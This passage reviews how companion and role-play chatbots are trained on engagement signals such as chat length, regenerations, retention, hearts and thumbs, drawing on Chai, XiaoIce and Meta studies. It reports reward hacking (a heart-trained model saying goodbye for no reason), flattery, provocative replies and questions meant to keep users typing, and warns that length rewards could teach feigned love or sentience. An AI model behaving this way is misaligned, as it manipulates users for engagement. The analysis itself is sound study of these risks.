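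They also acknowledge that their reward can penalize justified change. A character who never softens, whatever the user has done for her, can be as unconvincing as one who softens at once. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) addresses a related problem by having a model keep a running record of a persona. At each turn, the model uses new evidence to update the record, holds it until it is confirmed, or ignores it. The model is trained on these decisions one at a time with SFT, then with PPO, using a reward for both making correct changes and keeping the rest of the persona intact. If Ilse's profile said that she trusts people who help with the lamp, this approach could let her warm to a user who did so but not to one who only praised the sea.

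Another option is to give a single reward at the end of the conversation. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) does this while training a model on conversations with itself. This is simpler than judging every line, but it is hard to tell from one score which of twenty replies was the mistake. A single final reward also lets the model learn to sacrifice one reply to improve later ones. If the score measured fidelity to the character, the model playing Ilse might learn to refuse an early compliment that would have led her out of character. It might instead learn to stop her story just as the sail appeared if the score counted messages, since the user would have to write again to hear the rest.

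## Conversation length, regenerations and retention as rewards

Companion apps already record how long people chat, which replies they discard and whether they come back. Developers can use these signals as training labels without paying annotators, and the signals come from the people the app is for. But they are hard to interpret, because a user who stops writing may be bored with the character or may have fallen asleep.

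### Turns per session

Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, was an early product that used conversation length as its main measure of success. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines this as the average number of turns per session. XiaoIce averaged 5 turns in its first generation and 23 by its fourth, in 2016. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the researchers' own study. The earlier *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports a single session of 7,151 turns that lasted more than 29 hours. The developers limited sessions to 30 minutes to make users take breaks.

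Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate this number. A bland question such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong a chat, but few people return to a bot that keeps asking it. Useful skills can shorten a chat, because someone who gets a quick weather forecast has less reason to keep typing. To account for this, they averaged the number over one to six months of conversations.

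A long averaging period doesn't fully solve the problem, because users who have left no longer count toward the average. If ten users average 10 turns a session and ten others who visit equally often average 30, the overall average is 20, but it rises to 30 if the first ten leave. XiaoIce's developers also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal such a loss. Between the fourth and sixth generations, that number rose from 150 million to 660 million while the average stayed at 23 turns, so one measure can change without the other.

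### Chai's labels

XiaoIce's developers used conversation length to judge the whole product, while Irvine and colleagues used it to label every reply in their 2023 study. They had 50 million partial conversations from Chai's app, each ending with a chatbot reply. The data included how many more messages the user sent after each reply, whether the user regenerated it, and any star rating it received.

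The continuation label counts a reply as good if the user sent at least K more messages, so the last K replies of every conversation count as bad. The regeneration label counts a reply as bad if the user asked for another version. The star label counts a reply as good if it received at least a chosen number of stars, up to four.

Suppose Ilse gives five replies. The user regenerates the second, keeps the new version and leaves after the fifth. With K set to 2, the continuation label marks the fourth and fifth replies as bad, even if the fifth was an appropriate goodnight. The regeneration label marks only the discarded version of the second reply as bad. A combined label marks all three as bad.

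The reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model. The smallest had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the character model whose replies it scored. Each reward model takes the recent conversation and a reply, then estimates the probability p that the reply has a good label. Its loss is −log p if the label is good and −log(1 − p) if it is bad. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this doesn't require a second reply for comparison. But much of what the model learns is about the conversation rather than the reply, since a devoted user will probably keep typing no matter what Ilse writes. This does little harm in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same message.

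Chai used best-of-N with four candidates for each message. The researchers first tested each reward model against a baseline with no reward model for at least twelve hours, comparing mean conversation length. If a model beat the previous best, they tested it for 30 days on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group.

On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations on Chai had ten or fewer messages, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The researchers excluded conversations of more than 100 messages to keep a few very long ones from dominating the average. This makes the average more stable, but it also means that if better replies extend a chat from 90 messages to 110, the chat is excluded and the average falls.

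### The 30-day comparison

The most informative test compared three reward models, each trained on a different label, against a control group that had no reward model. All figures are changes relative to the control group.

| Label | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
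| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying retention rate. If 100 of every 1,000 new users had been active on day 30 without a reward model, the combined label would have raised that to about 130. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the 12.6-point gap between the first two labels is probably real, but the combined label's 5.6-point lead over the regeneration label could easily be due to chance.

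According to the abstract, the method increases conversation length by up to 70%, which "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%, but the two figures come from different tests. The model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the one that lengthened them most had the smallest gain in retention.

### Why longer chats brought back fewer users

A user's total activity depends on both the length of each visit and the number of visits. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar split for online stores, multiplying the reward per recommendation by recommendations per session and sessions per month. Suppose a user sends Ilse 20 messages on each of ten visits a month. If her replies start drawing 25 messages a visit but the user comes only eight times, the total is still 200,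 though a test that measured only session length would show a 25% improvement.

The continuation label rewards any reply that gets another message or two, whether it is interesting, ends on a cliffhanger or irritates the user. A regeneration is closer to a judgment of the reply itself, because the user has read what Ilse wrote and wants a different reply, often while intending to continue the conversation. A reward model trained on regenerations should therefore learn to penalize replies that spoil the story, and users who see fewer of those have more reason to come back. The combined label also doesn't count a provocative reply as good if the user discards it.

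This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and one result complicates it. The continuation model reduced regenerations slightly more than the model trained on regenerations did, so fewer regenerations alone can't explain the extra retention. Perhaps the two models avoided different kinds of bad reply, or the continuation model also favored something that later discouraged users from returning. A description of the replies each model chose would have helped to settle this, but Irvine and colleagues don't provide one.

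In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used public conversations with BlenderBot, Meta's research chatbot, to train a model that predicts whether the user will reply. For each chatbot message, they sampled 20 candidates and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of a reply. As a control, they also chose the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

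| Share of replies that are | Ordinary BlenderBot | Most probable | Most likely to get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 32.5% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| Off topic | 11.5% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| Controversial | 17.0% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Unfriendly | 9.0% | 7.0% | 12.5% |

Human judges did not prefer the replies chosen with the continuation label to ordinary ones. Most of the increase in questions also appeared in the control, so the label explains only part of it. The increase in controversial replies did not appear in the control, and Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke users into answering again. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method, so the smaller differences may be noise. Signals based on users' positive reactions reduced controversial replies, so learning from users does not necessarily increase them.

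Longer chats can also be associated with more worrying content. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply attached may write more and talk more about love. But a reward model trained on conversation length learns from the correlation whatever its cause, and could teach Ilse to hint that she is in love and sentient.

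### Data, samples and speed

Chai's reward models benefited more from extra data than from extra size. Irvine and colleagues found that ten times as many training examples added 11.4 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5.0. For a team with plenty of logs, this strongly favors a small reward model, which also needs less compute to run on every candidate.

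However, conversation length was a poor guide to which label to use. With 12 million examples, continuation labels lengthened conversations by 51% and regeneration labels by 21%, but continuation labels did worse on retention in the 30-day test. Allowing only record-breaking models into the long test has the same weakness, because it could exclude a label that brings people back without making them talk longer.

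Increasing the candidates from 4 to 8 lengthened conversations by another 6.9%, and going from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. But adding one second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. A two-second slowdown would therefore cancel most of the benefit of going from 4 to 8 candidates. Chai kept using four candidates in later experiments. Chai Research says in a blog post that it could not feasibly test 32 or more because the delay was too long.

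Newer evidence also shows that longer waits make people more likely to stop chatting. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this using slowdowns caused by congestion at model providers, which affect the wait but not the text. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange cut the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. In a collection of 4.4 million ChatGPT responses, users were also less likely to continue after congestion slowed replies.

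These were general assistants, but the finding matters for anyone who trains a model on whether users continue the conversation. If a slow server drives a visitor away, the label counts against Ilse's last reply. Long replies also take longer to generate, so the label could penalize them for the wait instead of the content. It seems sensible to log the delay and give it to the reward model as a separate input during training. The developer can then set the delay to the same value for every candidate reply when the model scores them.

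Best-of-N may have another drawback, because the app must finish every candidate before it can show the best one. Chen and colleagues found that the same stored text won 57% of decisive votes when users had watched it appear as it was written, but only 29% when it appeared all at once. An app can reveal the chosen reply gradually, but users must still wait for it to start.

### Star ratings

Star ratings were among the least useful of Chai's signals, although they look like the most direct. The app asks for a rating on 5% of replies, and Chai Research says users rate about 1%, so users answer perhaps one request in five. Of the ratings, 84.3% are four stars, 10.8% are three, 3.1% are two and 1.6% are one.

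Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, at least three stars, or four stars. Conversations were 8.7% longer with the two-star model and 9.8% longer with the three-star model. They were only 1.2% longer with the four-star model, which is well within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding four-star ones.

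This may be because, with a cutoff of four stars, about two-thirds of the "bad" examples are three-star replies, which the users evidently thought were fine. The difference between three and four stars may depend more on how generous a user is than on what the character wrote. Comparing a rating with the same user's other ratings could help, but many users will have given too few. The tests also measured only conversation length, so star labels might have done better on retention, as regeneration labels did.

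### Regenerations as preference pairs

Chai used regenerations as labels on single replies, but they can also supply preference pairs. If a visitor discards one version of Ilse's answer and continues from another, the kept version becomes the chosen reply and the discarded one the rejected reply. Both answer the same message and usually come from the same model, which removes some of the misleading shortcuts that a model could learn from other pairs. Regenerations are also common. Chai Research reports that users retry about 20% of replies, or 14 million a day at the time of its post.

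People often regenerate a reply they like. They may want to see another way the story could go, or enjoy collecting versions. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user who has received 20 ideas for summer-camp themes asks for 20 more. The paper classes this as a repeated attempt without feedback, but the user may have been pleased with the first batch.

Suppose half of all regenerations come from dissatisfaction and half from a wish for variety. If the kept version is better 90% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second, 70% of the resulting preference pairs are correct. That is enough to train on, but a developer who assumed every regeneration came from dissatisfaction would expect 90%.

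A bigger problem is that only people who asked for a second version see it. These users tend to be pickier, or to be in a conversation that is going badly. Users might keep 80% of first versions but only 60% of second versions, even if the two are equally good on average. A reward model that treated each version as a separate example could learn that second versions are worse. Pairing versions from the same conversation avoids this mistake, but the rejected reply always comes before the kept one. The user may have kept the third version of Ilse's answer because it was the best, or because they were tired of regenerating.

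Regeneration data also doesn't show why the user wanted a new answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) scores regenerated answers both with and without the user's follow-up message, because the follow-up can make the original request more specific. A click on the regenerate button comes with no such message, so a badly written answer from Ilse looks the same in the data as one that was just too gruff for the user.

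Several changes would make these pairs more trustworthy. If the app lets users swipe back, choosing an earlier reply after seeing a later one is much stronger evidence of preference than stopping at the last. The app can also occasionally show two replies side by side in random order, so that users' preferences can be separated from the order in which they see the replies. Capping the number of pairs from each user also helps, because someone who regenerates 40 times otherwise contributes as many pairs as 40 people who regenerate once.

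Edits are a rarer but more precise signal. Chai Research says that users edit about 3% of replies, typically after several frustrated retries. The original and edited replies form a pair that differs only slightly, much like a reply and an annotator's rewrite of it. But the user may have changed the plot rather than corrected the character, for example by rewriting Ilse's answer so that she rows ashore to marry them.

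### Why retention is hard to use directly

If the goal is for users to return, the obvious reward is whether they do, but measuring day-30 retention takes at least 30 days, during which every user in the test must stay on the same model. Users may also leave because they start a new job, lose interest in role-play or find a rival app, regardless of what Ilse has written to them.

Retention also provides very little information per user. Suppose someone receives 300 replies in the first week and is active on day 30. The developer has one successful outcome and 300 replies that might have caused it. Working out which actions led to a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Labeling all 300 replies as good would reinforce the dull ones too, and the labels would not be independent evidence because they share one user and one outcome.

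Even a simple comparison of retention between two models takes many users. If 10% of users normally return, a test needs roughly 15,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. A test that large may be practical for a final check, but not for every change to a reward model.

Recommendation systems have the same difficulty, and *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) discusses the problem of crediting a user's return to individual items or sequences. A common solution is to add signals that arrive earlier. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses immediate feedback to guide learning because the return reward arrives only when a session ends. It estimates the two rewards separately so that immediate feedback interferes less with the retention goal.

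A proxy that works in one product may fail in another. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) argues that time spent and repeat viewing do not transfer directly to Pinterest, where saving or downloading an image is more informative. A long session could be a good sign for a detective mystery but a bad one for a bedtime story, so companion apps may need different proxies for different characters.

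The most useful test of proxies in chat comes from Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 outcomes after each reply. These included whether the user would express appreciation, gain an insight, disengage, or return within one, three or seven days. A developer can then score a reply by adding the predictions for desirable outcomes and subtracting those for undesirable ones. (Zhu also worked on the Chai study.)

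In simulated conversations, choosing among four replies by predicted return alone raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, while choosing by a combination of 26 outcomes raised it by 1.54. The median advantage of the selected reply was 0.010 with the return predictions and 0.140 with the combination, though part of that gap reflects scale, since the combined score adds up many more predictions. Rewarding longer messages from the user lowered predicted retention by 1.08 points and encouraged rumination.

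These retention figures are predictions from a model that estimated whether a user would return within three days, based on the user's first block of activity. It was right only 62% of the time. Even a whole conversation contains limited information about whether someone will come back, and a single reply contains less.

Zhu and colleagues then used the combined score to build preference pairs, trained the chatbot on them and tested it for three weeks on real users, with about 6,700 in each group. The share of users returning within seven days rose by 2.60 percentage points. Sessions became 19% shorter, and total active time didn't change significantly. This is better evidence than Chai's that return visits do not depend on longer chats, because return visits rose while sessions got shorter.

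It may have helped that the scoring penalizes the end of a session only if the conversation stops without a resolution, whereas Chai's continuation label penalizes every ending. Ilse could finish the story of her winter, say goodnight and still get a good score. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of this choice, and people who want mental health support may behave differently from people who want to talk to a character like Ilse. This kind of label also requires a model that can distinguish a satisfying ending from an abrupt one.

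### Chai's later work

In its next major paper, Chai tried to improve engagement by varying which model replied. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined two models with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion in *Blending Is All You Need*. The app picked one of the three at random for each reply. Each model read the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so it could pick up some of their style.

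In 30-day tests on Chai's users, the blend had higher retention and engagement (average time spent per visiting user) than any of its component models or OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.5. It needed about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models contribute different strengths, though users may also have enjoyed the variety itself.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 may reflect training for Chai's users more than blending. The smaller models had further training on conversations and used a Chai reward model to choose among replies, while the paper describes GPT-3.5 only as a closed model reached through OpenAI's service. The blend's advantage over its components is more convincing evidence for blending, because they had the same preparation. The paper does not measure character fidelity, and three models taking turns could easily give Ilse three slightly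 different voices.

The ranking might also change over a longer test. The 13-billion-parameter model, Vicuna, retained fewer users at first than the blend but lost them more slowly afterwards. Lu and colleagues estimate that Vicuna would need about a year to catch up. That is a long extrapolation from 30 days, but it shows that the choice of model can depend on how long retention is measured. Lu and colleagues also propose replacing the random choice of model with a classifier that learns which model should answer, using regenerations as one signal.

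More recent information comes mostly from the company's own pages. On its news page, Chai Research claims that blending improved retention by 30%, and that reinforcement learning continued to improve its model as it increased computing power tenfold. It names GRPO as one of the methods and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, as the base. On its *Applied Research* page, the company lists rejection sampling, DPO and model routing, and says that better AI increases things such as engagement and monetization. Neither page provides enough detail to assess these claims.

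Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, and two of its engineers also discussed engagement training in MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), a podcast episode that Chai sponsored. According to a summary by VoiceRank, the conversation covers what happens when a model trained for engagement starts ending every message with a question, exploiting people's instinct to answer. VoiceRank's page also includes a note from the podcast's makers that some discussion of possible negatives was cut.

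A team that uses best-of-N can check, without running a new experiment, whether its reward model favors replies that end in a question. It already has every candidate the reward model scored, so it can compare the share of selected and discarded replies that end that way. A share of 60% among the selected replies and only 30% among the discarded ones would show that the reward model favors questions. For Ilse, who dislikes small talk, even a small difference would be a reason to inspect the labels.

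## Thumbs-up, emoji reactions and follow-up messages as rewards

A long conversation or a return visit is hard to trace to any one reply, but users give a thumbs-up or a heart to a particular reply, and their next message may explain what was wrong with it. These signals therefore seem closer to a judgment of what Ilse wrote, although people also react for reasons that have little to do with her.

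### Predicting what the user will do

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user signals in Meta's character chats: whether the user continued within ten minutes, gave a love reaction, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback about the reply. They treated written feedback as a sign that the reply needed work.

Each model reads the context and a reply, then estimates the probability that the user will take the action. The loss is the same one Chai used for its reward models. If the model gives one of Ilse's replies a 20% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 1.61 if the user gives one and 0.22 if not. Meta mostly used models with 8 billion parameters, which fit the data well enough.

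The loss uses single replies instead of pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this reduces accuracy. They took an existing set of preference pairs, kept one random reply from each, and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs. But the labels came from annotators who had compared both replies, so they were much cleaner than real users' reactions.

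### Four biases

In a small study, Meta's continuation and thumbs-up models ranked character models mostly the same way as its preference reward model. Nie and colleagues still found the continuation and thumbs-up models unfit for direct reinforcement learning, because they have four biases that a policy could exploit.

Users often react late. Suppose a visitor asks Ilse about the wreck, she replies "Which one? There are nine," and two messages later she tells the story. The visitor gives the story a thumbs-up but not the question that led to it. A model trained on such data learns to give long answers instead of asking clarifying questions. In the Claude conversations that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes, each thumbs rating covers the whole conversation, so it can't be traced to a particular reply.

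People also tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when chatbots are often thanking and flattering them. Ilse might naturally say goodbye with "Mind the third step, it's loose," but that will get a low score if most approved farewells in the data are full of thanks and flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies by type of conversation. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation, and each supplies half the data. A model that recognized only the type of conversation would rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. This can distort training even when all the candidate replies answer the same message, because a flirtatious reply can make any conversation look like a romance. Training could then teach Ilse to flirt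 with users who want to hear about shipwrecks.

The fourth bias comes from the user's earlier mood. A visitor who has just written "best story I've heard all year" will probably approve of whatever Ilse says next. The reward model can predict this from the visitor's message alone, so it learns little about her reply. It might score four candidates at 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91. Those differences are probably noise, but GRPO would still train on them as strongly as on large differences.

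### Ranking samples instead

Meta kept only the continuation and thumbs-up models, which had performed most consistently. It used their outputs as additional scores when ranking sampled replies for rejection sampling.

In rejection sampling, as in best-of-N, a biased score can only affect which of a model's existing replies is selected, so a flirtatious reply can't win if none of Ilse's candidates flirts. Bias can still build up, though more slowly than in reinforcement learning, because each new model is trained on the winning replies and may then write the next round's candidates.

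The two models agreed with the preference model, but all three may have failed to detect the same problems. The two models' scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12 of the character model, yet version 12 failed to raise engagement among real users.

### Training for hearts

In a separate Meta project, Han and colleagues used a user signal directly in training. They ran their live tests on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, but Meta (2023) had already told developers that reinforcement learning from user feedback was vital in shaping its characters too.

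The signal was the love reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding on a reply. The researchers chose it partly because it correlated with retention. New users who hearted a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and are also more likely to come back.

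Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so a model that never predicted a heart would be right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. The resulting reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had trained directly for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable for a model that has.

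The researchers then trained the assistant on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. At each step, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. They compared two weights on the heart reward with a baseline, giving each version at least a million user prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
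| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280. Even if the link with retention were entirely causal, that rise would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. The moderate version's gain could be between 0.7% and 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user can give many hearts.

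Han and colleagues report clear reward hacking in the aggressive version. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them well and said goodbye each time. The moderate version didn't repeat itself like this, but both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

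Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which could make the method attractive to companion apps. However, the researchers didn't measure character fidelity, and added cheerfulness would push Ilse towards reply B. They suggest optimizing for hearts only among replies that the helpfulness model scores highly. Developers of a character model could filter replies by a fidelity score in the same way.

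### When nobody reacts

The heart model treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most people who enjoy a reply never react to it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish liking a reply from being inclined to react, and assume that a user reacts only when both are true.

If 70% of visitors like one of Ilse's replies and 2% of those give it a heart, then 69.6% of the visitors who gave no heart still liked it. A missing heart is therefore almost no evidence that a visitor disliked the reply. The inclination to react also varies with the kind of reply. People often copy a useful factual answer, for example, but rarely copy a line of open-ended dialogue, however much they enjoyed it.

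The proposed method trains one model to predict whether the user likes a reply and another to predict whether they would react. It then estimates how likely each reply without a reaction is to have been liked. But the logs show only the product of the two probabilities, so a reply liked by 80% of users, 1% of whom heart it, looks the same as one liked by 40%, 2% of whom heart it. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that these estimates are correct, and its experiments simulate reactions from existing ratings. An app could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users about replies they didn't react to.

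### Learning from what users say next

Far more users send a follow-up message than press a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chatbot for software developers, found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of turns. About 83% of the developers' messages followed a chatbot reply, so the wording of those messages could indicate what the developers thought of the reply.

Pang and colleagues had already tried this with BlenderBot, using the length and mood of the user's next message as labels. As in their continuation experiment, a classifier chose among 20 candidate replies. When it chose the reply most likely to draw a message of at least 20 words, human judges preferred that reply 43% of the time and BlenderBot's ordinary reply 31% of the time. When it chose the reply most likely to draw a joyful message of at least five words, judges preferred the chosen reply 36.5% of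 the time and the ordinary one 27%, and the share of controversial replies fell from 17% to 8.5%.

These gains are encouraging given that the classifiers were only 60% to 76% accurate on balanced data. But a user's mood is a poor measure of quality in fiction. If Ilse describes how a crew drowned and the visitor writes "I'm in tears", the story has worked, yet a reward for joy would score it as a failure.

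*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses the user's request in a follow-up message as feedback, rather than the message's mood. The researchers had GPT-4o classify user messages from a million ChatGPT conversations. Users asked for another attempt and gave some feedback in 26.5% of messages, but expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%, since satisfied users often leave without replying.

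For each request with feedback, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the reply to follow the feedback. The model then trains with DPO on pairs in which the rewrite is the chosen reply and the original is the rejected one. The prompt also includes a short summary of that user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations, so the model can learn to give statistics to a user who likes them without giving them to everyone. When there is no feedback, the method samples 64 replies, uses a reward model to score them based on the summary, and pairs the best with the worst.

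A judge model compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of comparisons, and training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%. However, training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised it to 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. The version that scored sampled replies reached 51.3%. In a small human study, ten participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

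Filtering mattered even more than the feedback did. Without a reward model to remove bad pairs, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

The results may not carry over to role-play. In a sample of these ChatGPT users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and only 4.9% preferred casual, friendly ones. The filter also drops pairs whose rejected reply is shorter than 1,878 (presumably characters, so about 300 words), and anything Ilse would say is far shorter than that.

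Follow-up messages are also more ambiguous in a story. If a visitor tells Ilse "Be nicer to me," a rewrite would probably resemble reply B, and DPO would train the model to prefer it. But the visitor may be speaking in character and hoping for a sharp answer. Checking each rewrite against the character profile would catch many of these cases.

A newer method needs neither rewrites nor a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recompute the probability of every token in its earlier reply:

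advantage of token i = log( π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) )

Here o is the user's next message. Suppose a visitor objects that Ilse would never say "wonderful", and the probability of that word falls from 40% to 2%. The word's advantage is then −3.0, so training makes it less likely in future.

Training on 14,000 conversations chosen for containing feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test for assistants, from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, it rose to 50.7%. In the researchers' examples, follow-ups unrelated to the reply had almost no effect. But many role-play messages continue the story without judging the reply. If the visitor writes "That sail is my brother's boat!", the method might reward Ilse for any word that anticipated the brother. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback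 from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behavior.

### Comparing the signals

The table gives the best available figures for how often users provide each signal. For comparison, Chai's users regenerate about 20% of replies and give star ratings to about 1%.

| Signal | Who gives it | How often | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing within ten minutes | Every user, without meaning to | Every reply gets a label | Whether the user had more to say | Bedtime, interruptions, cliffhangers |
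| Love reaction | Users who press and hold on a reply | 0.1% of Meta AI's replies | Affection or gratitude | Goodbyes, cheerful tone |
| Thumbs-up | The few who rate replies | 0.6% of turns in the developer study, including thumbs-down | Approval | Flattery at the end, earlier mood |
| Thumbs-down | The few who rate replies | Included above | Annoyance | Justified refusals, earlier mood |
| Written feedback | Users willing to explain | Meta gives no figure | A particular fault | Some users complain more than others |
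| Mood of the next message | Everyone who writes again | Up to 83% of messages in the developer study | How the user feels | The mood of the story |
| Request for another attempt, with feedback | Users who want something changed | 26.5% of messages to ChatGPT | What the user wanted instead | New ideas, changes of plot |

Hearts and continuation have opposite biases when a visitor says good night and leaves. The continuation label counts Ilse's farewell as a failure, while the heart model gives it a high score if it is sweet enough. Adding the two scores would not reliably cancel the errors, so it seems better to remove farewells from both sets of training data and have annotators judge them against the character profile.

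## Testing for engagement and catching over-optimization

A reward model's score predicts what people will like, so developers need to check it against real people. Meta used annotators and reward models to compare early versions of its character model. After the public launch in July 2024, it also tested each new version on a random sample of users. Live tests are more trustworthy, but they are slower and expose users to a model that may be worse than the old one.

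### Comparisons before release

In side-by-side judging, an annotator chats with a character and sees a reply from both the new model and its predecessor at each turn. Nie and colleagues continued the conversation with one of the two replies chosen at random, regardless of which the annotator preferred, so that neither model gained an advantage by shaping the conversation. But this can hide drift. If the new model makes Ilse soften too quickly, about half of her replies in the conversation will still be the old model's gruffer ones, which will pull her back into character.

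Annotators preferred each of versions 2 to 7 of Meta's model to the version before it, but only in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Reliably detecting a true preference of 52% takes roughly 5,000 comparisons, so a small panel would miss most of these gains. The gains still added up, and the model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7.

The reward-model win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new model's reply above the old one's. It is much cheaper than human judging, and Meta kept the test prompts separate from its training data. For the same six versions, it ranged from 53.6% to 57.6% and was always higher than the human figure. Version 4 won 57.4% of comparisons with the reward model and 50.2% with people. The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap, but a model trained to score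 well on a reward model also tends to do better on it than in other evaluations.

### Breadth and depth

For a live test, Meta randomly assigns users to the new model or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compares the groups over one week. Random assignment means that a holiday or a newly popular character should affect both groups about equally. The two main measures are

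breadth = average over all users of (periods in which the user was active / periods in the test)

depth = total activity of all users / number of users with any activity

Suppose a test counts active days and messages over seven days, with ten users in each group. In the old model's group, four users talk to Ilse on five days each, and each sends 100 messages in total. Breadth is 20 active days out of 70, or 28.6%, and depth is 100 messages per active user. In the new model's group, four users behave the same way, but two more try Ilse on a single day and send ten messages each. Breadth rises to 31.4%, while depth falls to 70.

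Depth is 30% lower in the second group because the average now includes two light users, even though nobody talks to Ilse less. Conversely, a model that drives away casual visitors can increase depth without making anyone more interested. Total activity per assigned user is therefore worth reporting too, and here it rises from 40 messages to 42.

### Meta's eight public releases

Meta released the last eight of its fifteen versions between August 2024 and March 2025. The table compares each with the model it was meant to replace. The margins of error are approximate.

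| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
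| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

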